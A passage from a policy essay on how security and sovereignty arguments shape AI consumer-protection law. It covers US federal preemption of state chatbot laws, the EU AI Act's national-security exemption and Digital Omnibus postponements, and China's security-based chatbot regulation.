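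| Texas TRAIGA | Among other things, a ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material | Almost certainly preempted, according to Bullock |
| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act and similar laws | Child safety on chatbots | Disputed |

The companion-chatbot laws are the important case for the shield claim. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concludes that laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots would remain unaffected. Bullock is less sure, because courts may look at what a law does rather than what it claims to regulate. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law stopped California from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so the state banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a court might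 treat a state rule for chatbot operators as a rule for developers if a company could obey it only by retraining the model.

SB 243 would probably survive, because a company can show reminders and crisis-line numbers without changing the model. The hypothetical bill is more vulnerable because it requires testing before release, and the draft defines "development" to include evaluating, before deployment, whether a model meets safety thresholds. If a company builds its companion app on a model that another developer has already released, the state is requiring it to test a product, and the bill should survive. If the company trains its own model for the app, the same test looks like regulation of development. A teenager's protection would then depend, arbitrarily, on where the company got its model.

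Critics objected to the exchange rather than the security argument behind it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but would still vote against it as written. He worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. He also thinks it makes no political sense to take away developer-focused child-safety laws and offer nothing on child safety in return. He expects most of the AI safety community, along with child-safety advocates, would probably support the bill or stop opposing it if the sponsors amended the preemption clause so that it clearly replaced only state laws on catastrophic risk.

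In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the earlier draft. Its sponsors promised national standards for the largest developers, and in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the reasons for the bill again include both the patchwork of state laws and global leadership. By late September it was clear that Congress would not act before the midterm elections. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a weak one on electricity costs.

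### Who accepted the argument, and what it removed

By December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these proposals, and SB 243 was still law. The one significant consumer law to disappear was Colorado's, which the state's own legislature repealed.

The Trump administration embraced the security argument, but it was also one of the argument's main proponents. The House passed the moratorium as part of a huge budget bill, so the vote is weak evidence of what members thought about China. The Senate could have enabled preemption but refused. The second premise of the shield claim therefore holds in the executive branch but has so far failed in the legislature, which has most of the power to override state law.

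Supporters of preemption were most willing to exempt state laws on children's safety. Cruz conceded an exemption for these laws, Trump exempted them in his proposed legislation, and the White House repeated the concession in March 2026. The psychology of differential securitization would predict this, since parents can see what a chatbot does to a child and don't need an official to interpret it. Job applicants mostly never find out when an algorithm rejects them, and the White House offered no exemption for the law protecting them. The administration targeted that law by name, but even there its main complaint was ideological bias, and security was secondary.

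Preemption can also weaken oversight without becoming law, if states hold back for fear of a lawsuit or the loss of a grant. That effect is hard to observe, but it can't have been overwhelming. By July 2026 Bullock referred to "the many state child safety chatbot laws". On October 14 attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under general laws against unfair and deceptive practices, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, sees a new willingness among state officials to act quickly against AI developers. These examples don't show what states would have done without the federal threats, and some legislature may have dropped a good bill because of them.

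States also drop chatbot bills for reasons unrelated to China. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 and on the same day vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. He said its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban on minors' use of such products.

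### After the midterms

After the Democratic victory in November, the national leadership argument has to persuade Democrats. A moratorium with no federal rules attached failed in a Republican Senate and has even less chance in a Democratic one. Strict national rules would also be hard to pass because, as Londoño (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, any bill must survive the veto of a president who wants light regulation. Londoño's employer, the libertarian Cato Institute, regards that constraint as an opportunity. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but think that a federal standard is now possible.

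The executive order is still in effect, and opposition to it continues. EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the group has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025.

A bargain that both Trump and a Democratic Congress could accept would probably resemble the Great American AI Act, which trades some state authority for federal rules on frontier models. If Congress passed such a law in mid-2027 and kept the three-year limit, preemption would last until mid-2030, well over a year after Trump leaves office. Whether states could pass a companion-chatbot bill during those years would depend on how the law defined "development". Congress could remove the doubt by adding state laws that protect children who use chatbots to the list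 of laws that the draft preserves.

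## National security exemptions in European law

American supporters of preemption tried to remove state rules on AI in general. European legislators made a narrower concession to security by exempting military and intelligence uses of AI from their rules. Exemption is one of the six ways security framing could weaken consumer oversight, so it matters whether a company could claim this exemption for a companion chatbot.

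### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used for credit scoring. Chatbots must be identified to users as software, and most other systems face no duties.

Article 2(3), in the text that the Council of the EU published, has three parts:

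- The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work.
- It does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" someone markets, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".
- It does not apply to a system outside the EU market if people in the EU use its output exclusively for those purposes.

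The word "exclusively" narrows the clause less than it seems to, because it describes the purpose of each sale, deployment or use, not the whole life of the product. For example, a company that sells a translation program to anyone who wants it has to follow the Act. But when an intelligence officer uses the program to read intercepted messages, that use is exclusively for national security, so the Act does not apply to it. The same exclusion covers a private contractor who reads the messages on the agency's behalf.

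Mixed cases fall under recital 24. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which help courts interpret it but create no duties themselves. This one contains three rules:

- If someone uses a military or security system for another purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies and that user has to make the system comply.
- If a company sells one system for both excluded and ordinary purposes, the Act applies and the company has to comply.
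- If an army or intelligence agency uses a civilian system for security purposes, the Act does not apply to that use.

The recital's opening sentence omits "exclusively", so someone who read it alone might think that any military purpose was enough for the exemption. The February 2025 guidelines on banned practices follow the stricter wording of the article. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that they are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the clause means. Legislators could have rewritten the clause when they postponed the duties on high-risk systems in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the amended text in *Article 2 Scope* keeps the same wording.

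The AI Act covers ordinary policing, because its definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security. A police force therefore cannot avoid the rules just by citing a danger to the public. However, the line between public security and national security is hard to draw.

### The treaty and the Court of Justice

The EU has only the powers its member states have given it, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as each state's sole responsibility. Recital 24 of the AI Act relies on that article to justify the exemption. It adds that intelligence work has its own operational needs and national rules, and that public international law is a better framework for lethal force than a law about products.

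In two judgments on 6 October 2020, the EU Court of Justice rejected the way governments have tended to read Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, as excluding everything they do for national security from EU law. One of them, *Privacy International*, concerned British rules requiring telecom companies to hand communications data to the intelligence agencies in bulk. The judges accepted that states define their own security interests, but held that a national security purpose "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

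The *La Quadrature du Net* case concerned rules requiring companies to retain data about their customers' communications. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, explains that the judges limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity. EU law governs an order that makes a phone company store everyone's call records, but not an agency's interception of messages with its own equipment.

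The Court also defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society from activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. The general and permanent risk of disorder or serious crime falls under public security instead. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) reports that in the later *SpaceNet* case, the judges required a threat to be "genuine and present or foreseeable" before a state could order indiscriminate data retention for a limited period. Vogiatzoglou finds this test hard to use for AI, since a developer that puts a product on the market cannot know whether a future threat will be immediate or merely general.

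Vogiatzoglou also argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with the 2020 case law because it excludes private contractors as well as governments. The conflict is less clear than Vogiatzoglou suggests. The judgments stop a government from escaping an EU law that covers its activity, but they do not require the EU to pass such a law. The exclusion is part of the AI Act, so a government that relies on it is following EU law. Vogiatzoglou's argument about data protection is stronger. If an agency's AI system uses personal data that an internet provider collected, EU data protection law still applies, even if the AI Act excludes the system.

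### How the clause got there

The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, excluded only AI for exclusively military purposes. The national security exclusion came from the member states. Earlier that year they had tried to put an almost identical clause into a proposed regulation on electronic privacy, an attempt Vogiatzoglou interprets as a response to the Court's judgments.

Slovenia, which chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate, in the second half of 2021, circulated a compromise text. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022), a civil liberties organisation, complained that the text's military exemption was vague. It asked whether the exemption would cover systems that companies develop on their own initiative to sell to armies, and whether it would extend to peacekeeping and conflict prevention. The final text excludes any system that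 a company markets exclusively for military purposes, which resolves the first question. It is less clear about peacekeeping, since recital 24 excludes defence but treats humanitarian work as civilian.

The Council and the European Parliament settled the clause's final form late in their negotiations, which ended in a deal in December 2023. Vogiatzoglou attributes the clause to the member states as a group rather than to particular governments. Slovenia's role is weak evidence of what it wanted, because the country chairing the Council drafts compromises for all members. The process was an example of the quiet securitization that the Paris School studies.

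### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, has an AI convention with a broader exemption (Council of Europe, 2024). Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", which can include activities that do not serve national security exclusively. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether.

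Unlike the AI Act, the convention explicitly requires states to carry out exempt activities in line with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for democratic institutions. According to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report, any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The report also explains that the convention still covers dual-use systems and regular police work, as long as national security is not at stake.

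Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's national security clause a "blanket exemption". CINGO, the Council of Europe's body of non-governmental groups, had opposed such limits during the negotiations. Its *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) based its argument on the European Convention on Human Rights, the cornerstone of the Council of Europe's work. This objection is strong because the human rights convention applies to national security. That also limits the damage, since states remain bound by the human rights convention when they use the exemption.

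The convention has little direct effect on consumer products. It places obligations on states, and each state may choose how to address the risks from private companies' AI.

### Four cases

Suppose an arms manufacturer builds a targeting system for artillery and sells it only to armies. The system is sold and used exclusively for military purposes, so the AI Act does not apply, and the law of armed conflict governs how soldiers use it. If an army lends the system's image-recognition software to a rescue team after an earthquake, the Act applies to its use in the rescue, and the rescue team has to ensure that the software complies.

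If a developer sells the same chatbot to an army and to the public, the Act covers the chatbot because it is also sold for ordinary purposes. The army can still use it to summarise intelligence without following the Act, but the army's contract does not change the developer's obligations to consumers. The European Commission expects the provider of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation before release. The Act also bans AI that exploits age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, so the fifteen-year-old in the hypothetical case would keep that protection.

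A developer could make a separate version of its AI system for the army alone, which the EU AI Act would not cover, but the public would never use that version. The developer would probably still have duties for the underlying general-purpose model, because the military and national security exemption in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, whereas the exemption for scientific research mentions both systems and models.

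Whether the AI Act covers a border-control risk score depends on who uses it and why. French travel authorities have used such scores since 2016 to flag passengers with suspicious routes or payment methods, according to Prabu and Wisniak. If border guards use a score to decide whom to question, the Act applies, and the Commission's guidelines confirm that it also covers Frontex, the EU's border agency. If an intelligence service uses the same score to look for a terrorist, the Act does not apply. A traveller questioned by a guard cannot tell which rules apply. Vogiatzoglou expects some governments to try to extend the exemption to border management. Sander (2026) argues in *Constructing Security for the Twin Transitions* that the Act's framing of security already leaves migrants more open to control than to protection.

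The last case is police face recognition at a march. The Act bans police from using face recognition to identify people in public places in real time, except to find victims of certain crimes, prevent specific threats such as a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious cases. Even then, a judge or an independent authority must normally approve it first. The ban does not cover identifying people from recordings long afterwards, though police cannot avoid it by adding a short delay. But if an intelligence agency used the same cameras at the march to gather intelligence, the Act would not apply.

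### Hungary and the Pride march

Hungary came close to testing this last case. Viktor Orbán's government made it an offence to take part in Pride events and used face recognition against protesters, according to Prabu and Wisniak. They consider the use of face recognition a possible breach of the Act's ban on real-time identification. ECNL and two other rights groups urged the Commission to start infringement proceedings. As of early 2026, Hungary had not invoked the national security exemption.

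Prabu and Wisniak think a government could easily justify such surveillance as national security. A government could make that claim, but its case in court would be poor, because the police were enforcing a ban, which the Act treats as law enforcement, and a peaceful march is hard to describe as a threat to the structure of the state. Orbán's government used a different justification, rolling back LGBTQ+ rights in the name of "child protection", according to Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026). Concern for children helped to protect state AI rules in the American debate over preemption, but in Hungary it served as a reason to give the police more power, so neither national security nor child protection language has a fixed effect on oversight.

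Police banned the 2025 Budapest Pride march, but organisers estimated that 350,000 to 400,000 people came despite the threat of identification (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*). Orbán then lost power, and police allowed the June 2026 march even though the law behind the earlier ban was still in force. A lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union suspected that police allowed it because the government had changed.

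In October 2026 Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to reform the "child protection" law, but Bayer (2026) notes in *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* that human rights advocates still saw important gaps. According to NRK's *Ungarn opphever anti-LHBTQ-lover* (2026), the repealed provisions had been the basis for banning Pride parades. Repealing them does not in itself limit face recognition at other marches.

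Hungary did not need to argue that the national security exemption applied, because nobody enforced the prohibition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the bans took effect in February 2025, no authority had announced any enforcement action over them. Responsibility for enforcement is divided among many national bodies.

### Whether the exemption is necessary

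Critics worry most about secrecy. Prabu and Wisniak point to governments that have already cited national security to withhold software with no obvious connection to it. In 2018 the Spanish government refused to let Civio, a civil society group, see the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. Spain's Supreme Court rejected the national security argument in 2025 and ordered access. In Serbia, which is not an EU member, the government gave the same reason for refusing to show the equality commissioner an algorithm used in social services.

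Neither refusal relied on the AI Act, so they are evidence of how governments behave rather than of what the clause permits. Civio won, but correcting the bad claim took seven years, and a person wrongly refused an electricity voucher in the meantime would have had to pay the bill.

Defenders of the exemption can reply that intelligence services cannot work if their targets know their methods. Terrorists would avoid the patterns a service's software looks for if the service had to disclose them. This is a good argument for confidentiality, but a weaker one for complete exclusion. The AI Act already treats the police differently without exempting them, for instance by letting them register high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Legislators could have offered intelligence agencies something similar, with confidential checks by an independent body. Whether they should have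 depends largely on how well national oversight of these agencies works, which varies between countries, and on whether member states would have accepted any EU role.

Vogiatzoglou doubts that agencies will make much use of the exemption. Most depend on commercial suppliers, and a supplier that also wants to sell to police forces has to comply with the AI Act or build two systems. A product for intelligence agencies alone may not be profitable. But even when an agency uses a compliant product, the people it monitors gain little, because the agency's own use remains exempt.

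### When civil rules reach the military

The exemption also leaks in the other direction. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Cheverton (2025) argues that military exemptions are at best "porous" because armies and civilians use the same technology. She describes three ways that civil rules can affect defence:

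- They shape the market, and therefore which tools an army can buy.
- Judges' interpretations of civil law can limit what defence and security bodies may do.
- Compliance can add cost or risk to military projects.

Rules can affect military and security users even when those users are exempt, most clearly when the rules cover general-purpose models. If a rule makes a company change its model, an exempt army that builds on the model gets the changed version. Limits on police surveillance could also shrink the market for tools that counterterrorism units need.

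PrimerAI, which sells AI to defence customers, sponsored the paper, and most of the harms it describes are hypothetical. But Cheverton wants the armed forces to adopt civil technical standards and safety tools where they can, not just to face fewer rules. Adopting them would save money and make systems easier to share. She also wants defence officials to take part in debates about civil regulation instead of relying on exemptions.

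That advice matters for the shield claim because security concerns could weaken consumer protection through lobbying, even though the exemption itself doesn't cover consumer products. A defence ministry that trusts its exemption has no reason to care about rules for chatbots, but one that accepts Cheverton's argument has a reason to oppose strict rules on general-purpose models, which also power consumer products.

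### Consumers as targets of surveillance

The clause exempts almost no ordinary consumer products. A companion app sold to the public does not serve an exclusively military or security purpose, even if its developer also has a contract with an army. The Act also leaves the EU's other consumer protection and product safety laws in place. The clause mainly removes protection from people the state watches or assesses, such as travellers and protesters, when an authority acts for national security or successfully claims to.

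If an intelligence agency obtained a teenager's conversations with a companion app and used AI to search them for signs of extremism, the AI Act would not apply to the search. EU data protection law would still apply to an order requiring the company to hand over the conversations, because the company collected them. The Act would protect the teenager from a manipulative app, but only data protection and human rights law would offer protection from the agency.

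## Technological sovereignty and the postponement of EU rules

The AI Act's security exemption hardly affects consumer products. Postponement, another of the six routes to weaker rules, has affected far more people. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's requirements for software that ranks job applicants and assesses borrowers, while European leaders were describing AI as a matter of the continent's independence.

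### Sovereignty without an enemy

In EU usage, technological sovereignty is the ability to make and choose important technologies without depending on foreign companies or governments. The idea came from general politics rather than defence ministries. Emmanuel Macron listed digital technology among the foundations of a sovereign Europe in a 2017 speech at the Sorbonne, and Ursula von der Leyen made technological sovereignty an aim in her 2019 programme as a candidate for Commission president. *Beyond sovereignty as authority*, a study of EU policy on online platforms and semiconductors, describes digital sovereignty as an economic, societal and geopolitical project rather than a bid for self-sufficiency.

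National governments control their armies and intelligence services, while the EU's strongest powers are over the single market. The EU therefore pursues sovereignty mainly through subsidies, public purchasing and product rules. It can do so without treating another country as an enemy, since many of the suppliers Europe depends on are American.

Still, EU leaders increasingly mention sovereignty and security together. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, is Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy (Hallam and Jones, 2025, *Germany news*). Cybersecurity went through a similar change, as the EU first treated it as an economic question about the single market and later built a comprehensive security policy around it (Lingevičius, 2025, *Fortifying Digital Europe*). Lingevičius finds that EU policy still frames AI mostly in terms of risk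 rather than threat and seeks to protect fundamental rights, democracy and safety, but that the EU is under growing pressure to compete.

The political scientist Daniel Mügge saw this pressure early. Governments often provide security by making rules for companies, for example by requiring telecom firms to protect their networks. Mügge (2023), in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, argues that security concerns also shape regulation. Once officials treat digital technology as a security matter, regulators who used to deal with commercial questions have to consider rival powers too, which puts "more security in regulation". Mügge left open whether AI's military uses matter so much that the EU should regulate all AI with them in mind, and whether the alliance with the United States should take priority over a distinct European approach. Legislators settled much of the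 first question in 2024 by leaving military AI out of the AI Act, but the second is still unsettled.

Security arguments have helped the EU expand its industrial policy. Several member governments had long opposed state intervention in markets. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) argues that the Commission overcame their resistance by pointing to China and the United States, which were using trade dependence as a weapon and subsidising their own industries for security reasons. The Commission then set up new bodies to coordinate economic security, moved from policing competition after the fact to screening risks in advance, and won over businesses by presenting intervention as protection for the single market. The paper's examples are EU measures on chips, critical raw materials, foreign subsidies and joint industrial projects. Limited funding and disagreements between governments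 still restrict what the EU can do.

This is close to securitization in the Copenhagen School's sense, because the audience accepted measures it would otherwise have rejected. It also gave officials more power to check companies in advance, the opposite of what the shield claim predicts. Chander and Gürses (2024) object in *From Infrastructural Power to Redistribution* that the EU's digital agenda supports military and law enforcement projects.

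### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a European Parliament and Council regulation to amend the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final version, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on July 27, 2026. It changed the starting dates for high-risk systems:

- Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, must comply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026.
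- AI built into products such as toys, lifts and medical devices must comply from August 2, 2028, instead of August 2, 2027.

A company that starts selling a new program for ranking CVs in September 2026 will not yet have to check its training data for bias, document how the program works or make sure that a person can oversee it, duties that would have applied under the original timetable. An applicant whom the program ranks near the bottom in October will still have rights under data protection and discrimination law, but will first have to suspect that something went wrong. The Commission has also abandoned the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue.

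The delay could outlast 2027 for this program. The AI Act has a grace period for high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin. According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, a company may keep selling such a system without new obligations as long as its design stays the same. Moving the date back 16 months extends this exemption to products released in that time. A significant design change ends the exemption, and software changes often, so many programs will lose it. But a company that wants to keep it has a reason to avoid improvements.

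The Omnibus leaves consumer chatbots mostly unaffected. It did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are talking to software or the ban on harmful manipulation, and the National Law Review warns companies against treating it as a broad pause. It did delay the requirement to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text, giving developers whose systems were on the market before August 2, 2026 four extra months, until December 2. Belgium recorded its regret about this delay in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), saying that people need protection from deepfakes. A recent AI-generated video had falsely shown Catherine Connolly, a candidate for the Irish presidency, withdrawing from the race.

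### The reasons on the record

The Commission gave its reasons for the Omnibus in the proposal and again in its *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), after negotiators reached a deal in May. Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, made statements on the Council's position, the May deal and the final adoption. The first is in EACCNY's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*, a reprint of a Council press release. EACCNY also reprinted the second, and the third is in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Legislators gave the legal reasons in the recitals of the regulation itself.

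| Text | Missing standards, guidance or authorities | Compliance cost | Competitiveness | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Council presidency, March 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Council presidency, May 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commission, May 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Council presidency, June 2026 | No | No | Yes | No |
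| Final recitals, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not for the delay | No |
| Total | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

None of the six texts mentioned American pressure. Sovereignty came up only in statements by the Council presidency, which in March called simpler AI rules "essential for ensuring the EU's digital sovereignty". In the recitals, legislators justified the delay itself by citing standards, guidance and national authorities that were not ready on time, and the resulting costs. They mentioned competitiveness only when discussing help for companies that must follow both the AI Act and older product laws.

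The recitals are imperfect evidence of motive. The regulation's legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the single market, so the drafters had good reason to write about standards and costs even if some governments cared more about geopolitics. The statements to the press were for a different audience and needed less legal precision.

The lack of standards was a real problem. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and technical standards tell a company which tests will satisfy that requirement. Without them, a small firm might pay for the wrong tests. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), a paper from an industry lobby group, cited the same problem. But governments also cited the late appointment of national authorities, which was their own responsibility. In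 *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*, Armangau and Genovese (2025) report that some members of the European Parliament also blamed large technology companies, saying they had been slow to comply while spending more than ever on lobbying.

The Commission's original plan followed the standards argument closely. The high-risk rules would have started once the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, or on a final date if they never were. The Council chose fixed dates instead, and SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament's committees also wanted them, for predictability. For hiring and credit systems, the fixed date is the latest one the Commission had proposed, a delay of 16 months. If the standards are ready in early 2027, job applicants will still have to wait until December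 for the rules to apply. But the rules will now start even if the standards are late again, unless legislators change the law a second time. They could do so, since DIGITALEUROPE wanted the extra time for lawmakers to reconsider whether the Act works in practice, and Virkkunen has promised another round of simplification.

The Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million, less than a euro for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. It did no impact assessment, saying the changes were technical and left no policy options to compare. It also expected no change in the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the amendments did not alter which systems the Act covers or what it requires of them. But a duty to check hiring software for bias protects no applicants until it applies, and the Commission did not estimate how much the delay would harm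 them.

### Catching up, and American pressure

Ministers talked more openly about rivals. On November 18, 2025, the day before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, supported the delay because the United States and China were leading the AI race. "We simply cannot afford to hinder our companies' ability to innovate," she said. Her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, wanted companies to build products first and check their safety afterwards.

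This is the race frame as used by a country that is behind. The German government went further and made lighter regulation part of the definition of sovereignty. In the Federal Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*, digital sovereignty means removing bureaucratic hurdles and creating practical rules that promote innovation. By that definition, any rule an official considers unnecessary makes Europe less independent, regardless of who owns the companies that must follow it.

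It isn't clear that the delay makes Europe more independent. An American company that sells hiring software in Germany gets the same 16 months as a German one, and some members of the European Parliament feared that large American companies would gain the most. Supporters can answer that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms, which make up most European companies. That is a good argument for the parts of the Omnibus that simplify paperwork for small and medium-sized firms, but a weaker one for a delay that applies to every company.

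The United States was also pressing the EU to loosen its rules. JD Vance had criticised them in Paris in February 2025, and that August Donald Trump threatened places that regulate or tax digital services with tariffs or limits on chip exports. According to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*, the French and German leaders used sovereignty to defend Europe's right to make its own rules. In the same week, their governments agreed to propose simplifying EU law on AI, cybersecurity and data, moving in the direction Washington wanted even as they rejected its demands.

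Calcara and Meyers (2026) argue in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* that unless EU governments become more united, commitments made to avoid American tariffs and export controls, such as promises to buy large numbers of American AI chips, will keep shaping European AI policy. The threat of export controls is credible because Europe depends on those chips. A Biden-era rule that Trump later withdrew set stricter licensing requirements for chip exports to Poland, Greece, Portugal and several other EU countries than to the rest of the EU.

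The six texts don't mention American pressure, but this proves little because governments rarely admit to giving in to threats. The timing is better evidence. In October 2024 EU leaders asked for action on reports by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi on Europe's economy. They called for a "simplification revolution" on November 8, three days after Trump's re-election but more than two months before he took office. American pressure may have made the delay more attractive or harder to resist, but the push to simplify began before Trump could threaten tariffs as president.

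The Omnibus therefore only weakly supports the shield claim. It reduced protection for the public, at least for a time, and some of its supporters spoke about sovereignty and the race with China. But late standards and ordinary worries about cost and competitiveness would probably have been enough to cause a delay.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

The EU regulation that postponed the hiring rules also bans selling or using AI to generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

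The ban prohibits developers from marketing a system for this purpose, or a general image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such pictures and lacks reasonable safeguards against it. Legislators listed possible safeguards in the recitals, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, blocking certain outputs and acting on reports of misuse. Users break the law only if they intend to make the banned material. The ban on non-consensual images does not cover cartoons or medical images made with the patient's consent.

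The Commission's proposal did not include this ban, which the Council added in March 2026. By then, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, regulators had become very active on the subject. The Commission and authorities in Ireland and Britain opened formal investigations into sexualised AI images, such as those from Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. Belgium said it would support the Omnibus only if it included the ban, so adding this consumer protection helped at least one government accept the delay of other protections.

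Legislators described the images as sexual violence, mainly against women, and as a grave danger to children. They did not mention foreign rivals. The ban also weakens the argument that companies cannot follow AI rules before technical standards exist, since developers had about four months to decide for themselves what counts as a reasonable safeguard. However, a ban on one kind of image is simpler to obey than the high-risk rules, which are much longer and some of which require outside assessors whom governments had not yet approved.

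American politicians made a similar choice when they offered to leave child-safety laws in place but not rules on hiring software. In both places, people got more protection from harm they can see in a picture than from job rejections they may never be able to explain.

### Sovereignty as a reason for stricter rules

Europe can pursue independence without loosening any safety rule. At the Berlin summit, according to the Federal Chancellery, companies pledged to invest more than €12 billion in Europe's digital economy. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, also promised that the federal administration would buy more digital products from European suppliers. The Commission's highest estimate of the savings from its Omnibus proposal is less than 4% of the amount companies pledged. If Europe mainly lacks computing power and capital, postponing the hiring rules does little to provide them.

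Sovereignty can even be a reason to regulate more strictly. Europe has few frontier developers, so its main leverage over foreign ones is access to its market. The AI Act applies to any company that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever it is based. Without European rules, Europeans would use chatbots designed to satisfy American or Chinese law, which is also a kind of dependence. A government that took this view would want to enforce the Act against foreign products as soon as possible, though it might still help European start-ups with paperwork and testing facilities.

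The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. That covers the best-known consumer chatbots, most of which are American. The office can demand information, carry out inspections and impose fines. The Commission estimated in its proposal that the new work would need 53 staff, 15 of whom it could move from other jobs. National authorities keep control in some areas, such as policing, border management and banking.

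Legislators justified this change as a way to make supervision coherent and effective, not as a matter of sovereignty. A large company would find it harder to play regulators off against one another if a single office supervised it, and that office could build expertise faster than separate national ones. But the Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. If Washington threatened tariffs over a fine on an American chatbot company, the Commission would have to decide both whether to impose the fine and how to respond to the threat.

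## Security as a reason to regulate consumer AI in China

European governments talked about independence while they postponed rules on hiring software, whereas the Chinese government gives security as a reason to regulate chatbots. A company must complete an official procedure before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Chinese officials mean more by "security" than American or European ones do, so this is not simply the shield claim in reverse.

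### Political stability as a security matter

In 2014 Xi Jinping, China's leader, introduced a doctrine usually translated as "comprehensive national security". It extends security beyond defence and territory to fields such as the economy, culture, technology and information, and it treats political security, above all the Communist Party's rule, as fundamental. A consumer chatbot that gives an unapproved account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown is therefore a security problem even if no foreign power is involved. In securitization theory's terms, the party's rule is part of the referent object, the thing to be protected. Because *anquan* means both safety and security, translators render the same phrase as "safety assessment" in one Chinese rule and "security assessment" in another.

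Officials pair this doctrine with a formula about coordinating "development and security", which is routine enough to appear in the statistics bureau's annual report on the economy, 国家统计局's *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026). The formula does not rank the two goals, so both sides of an argument can use it. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) cites an analysis of the country's chatbot rules by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which puts the race argument in the party's own vocabulary.

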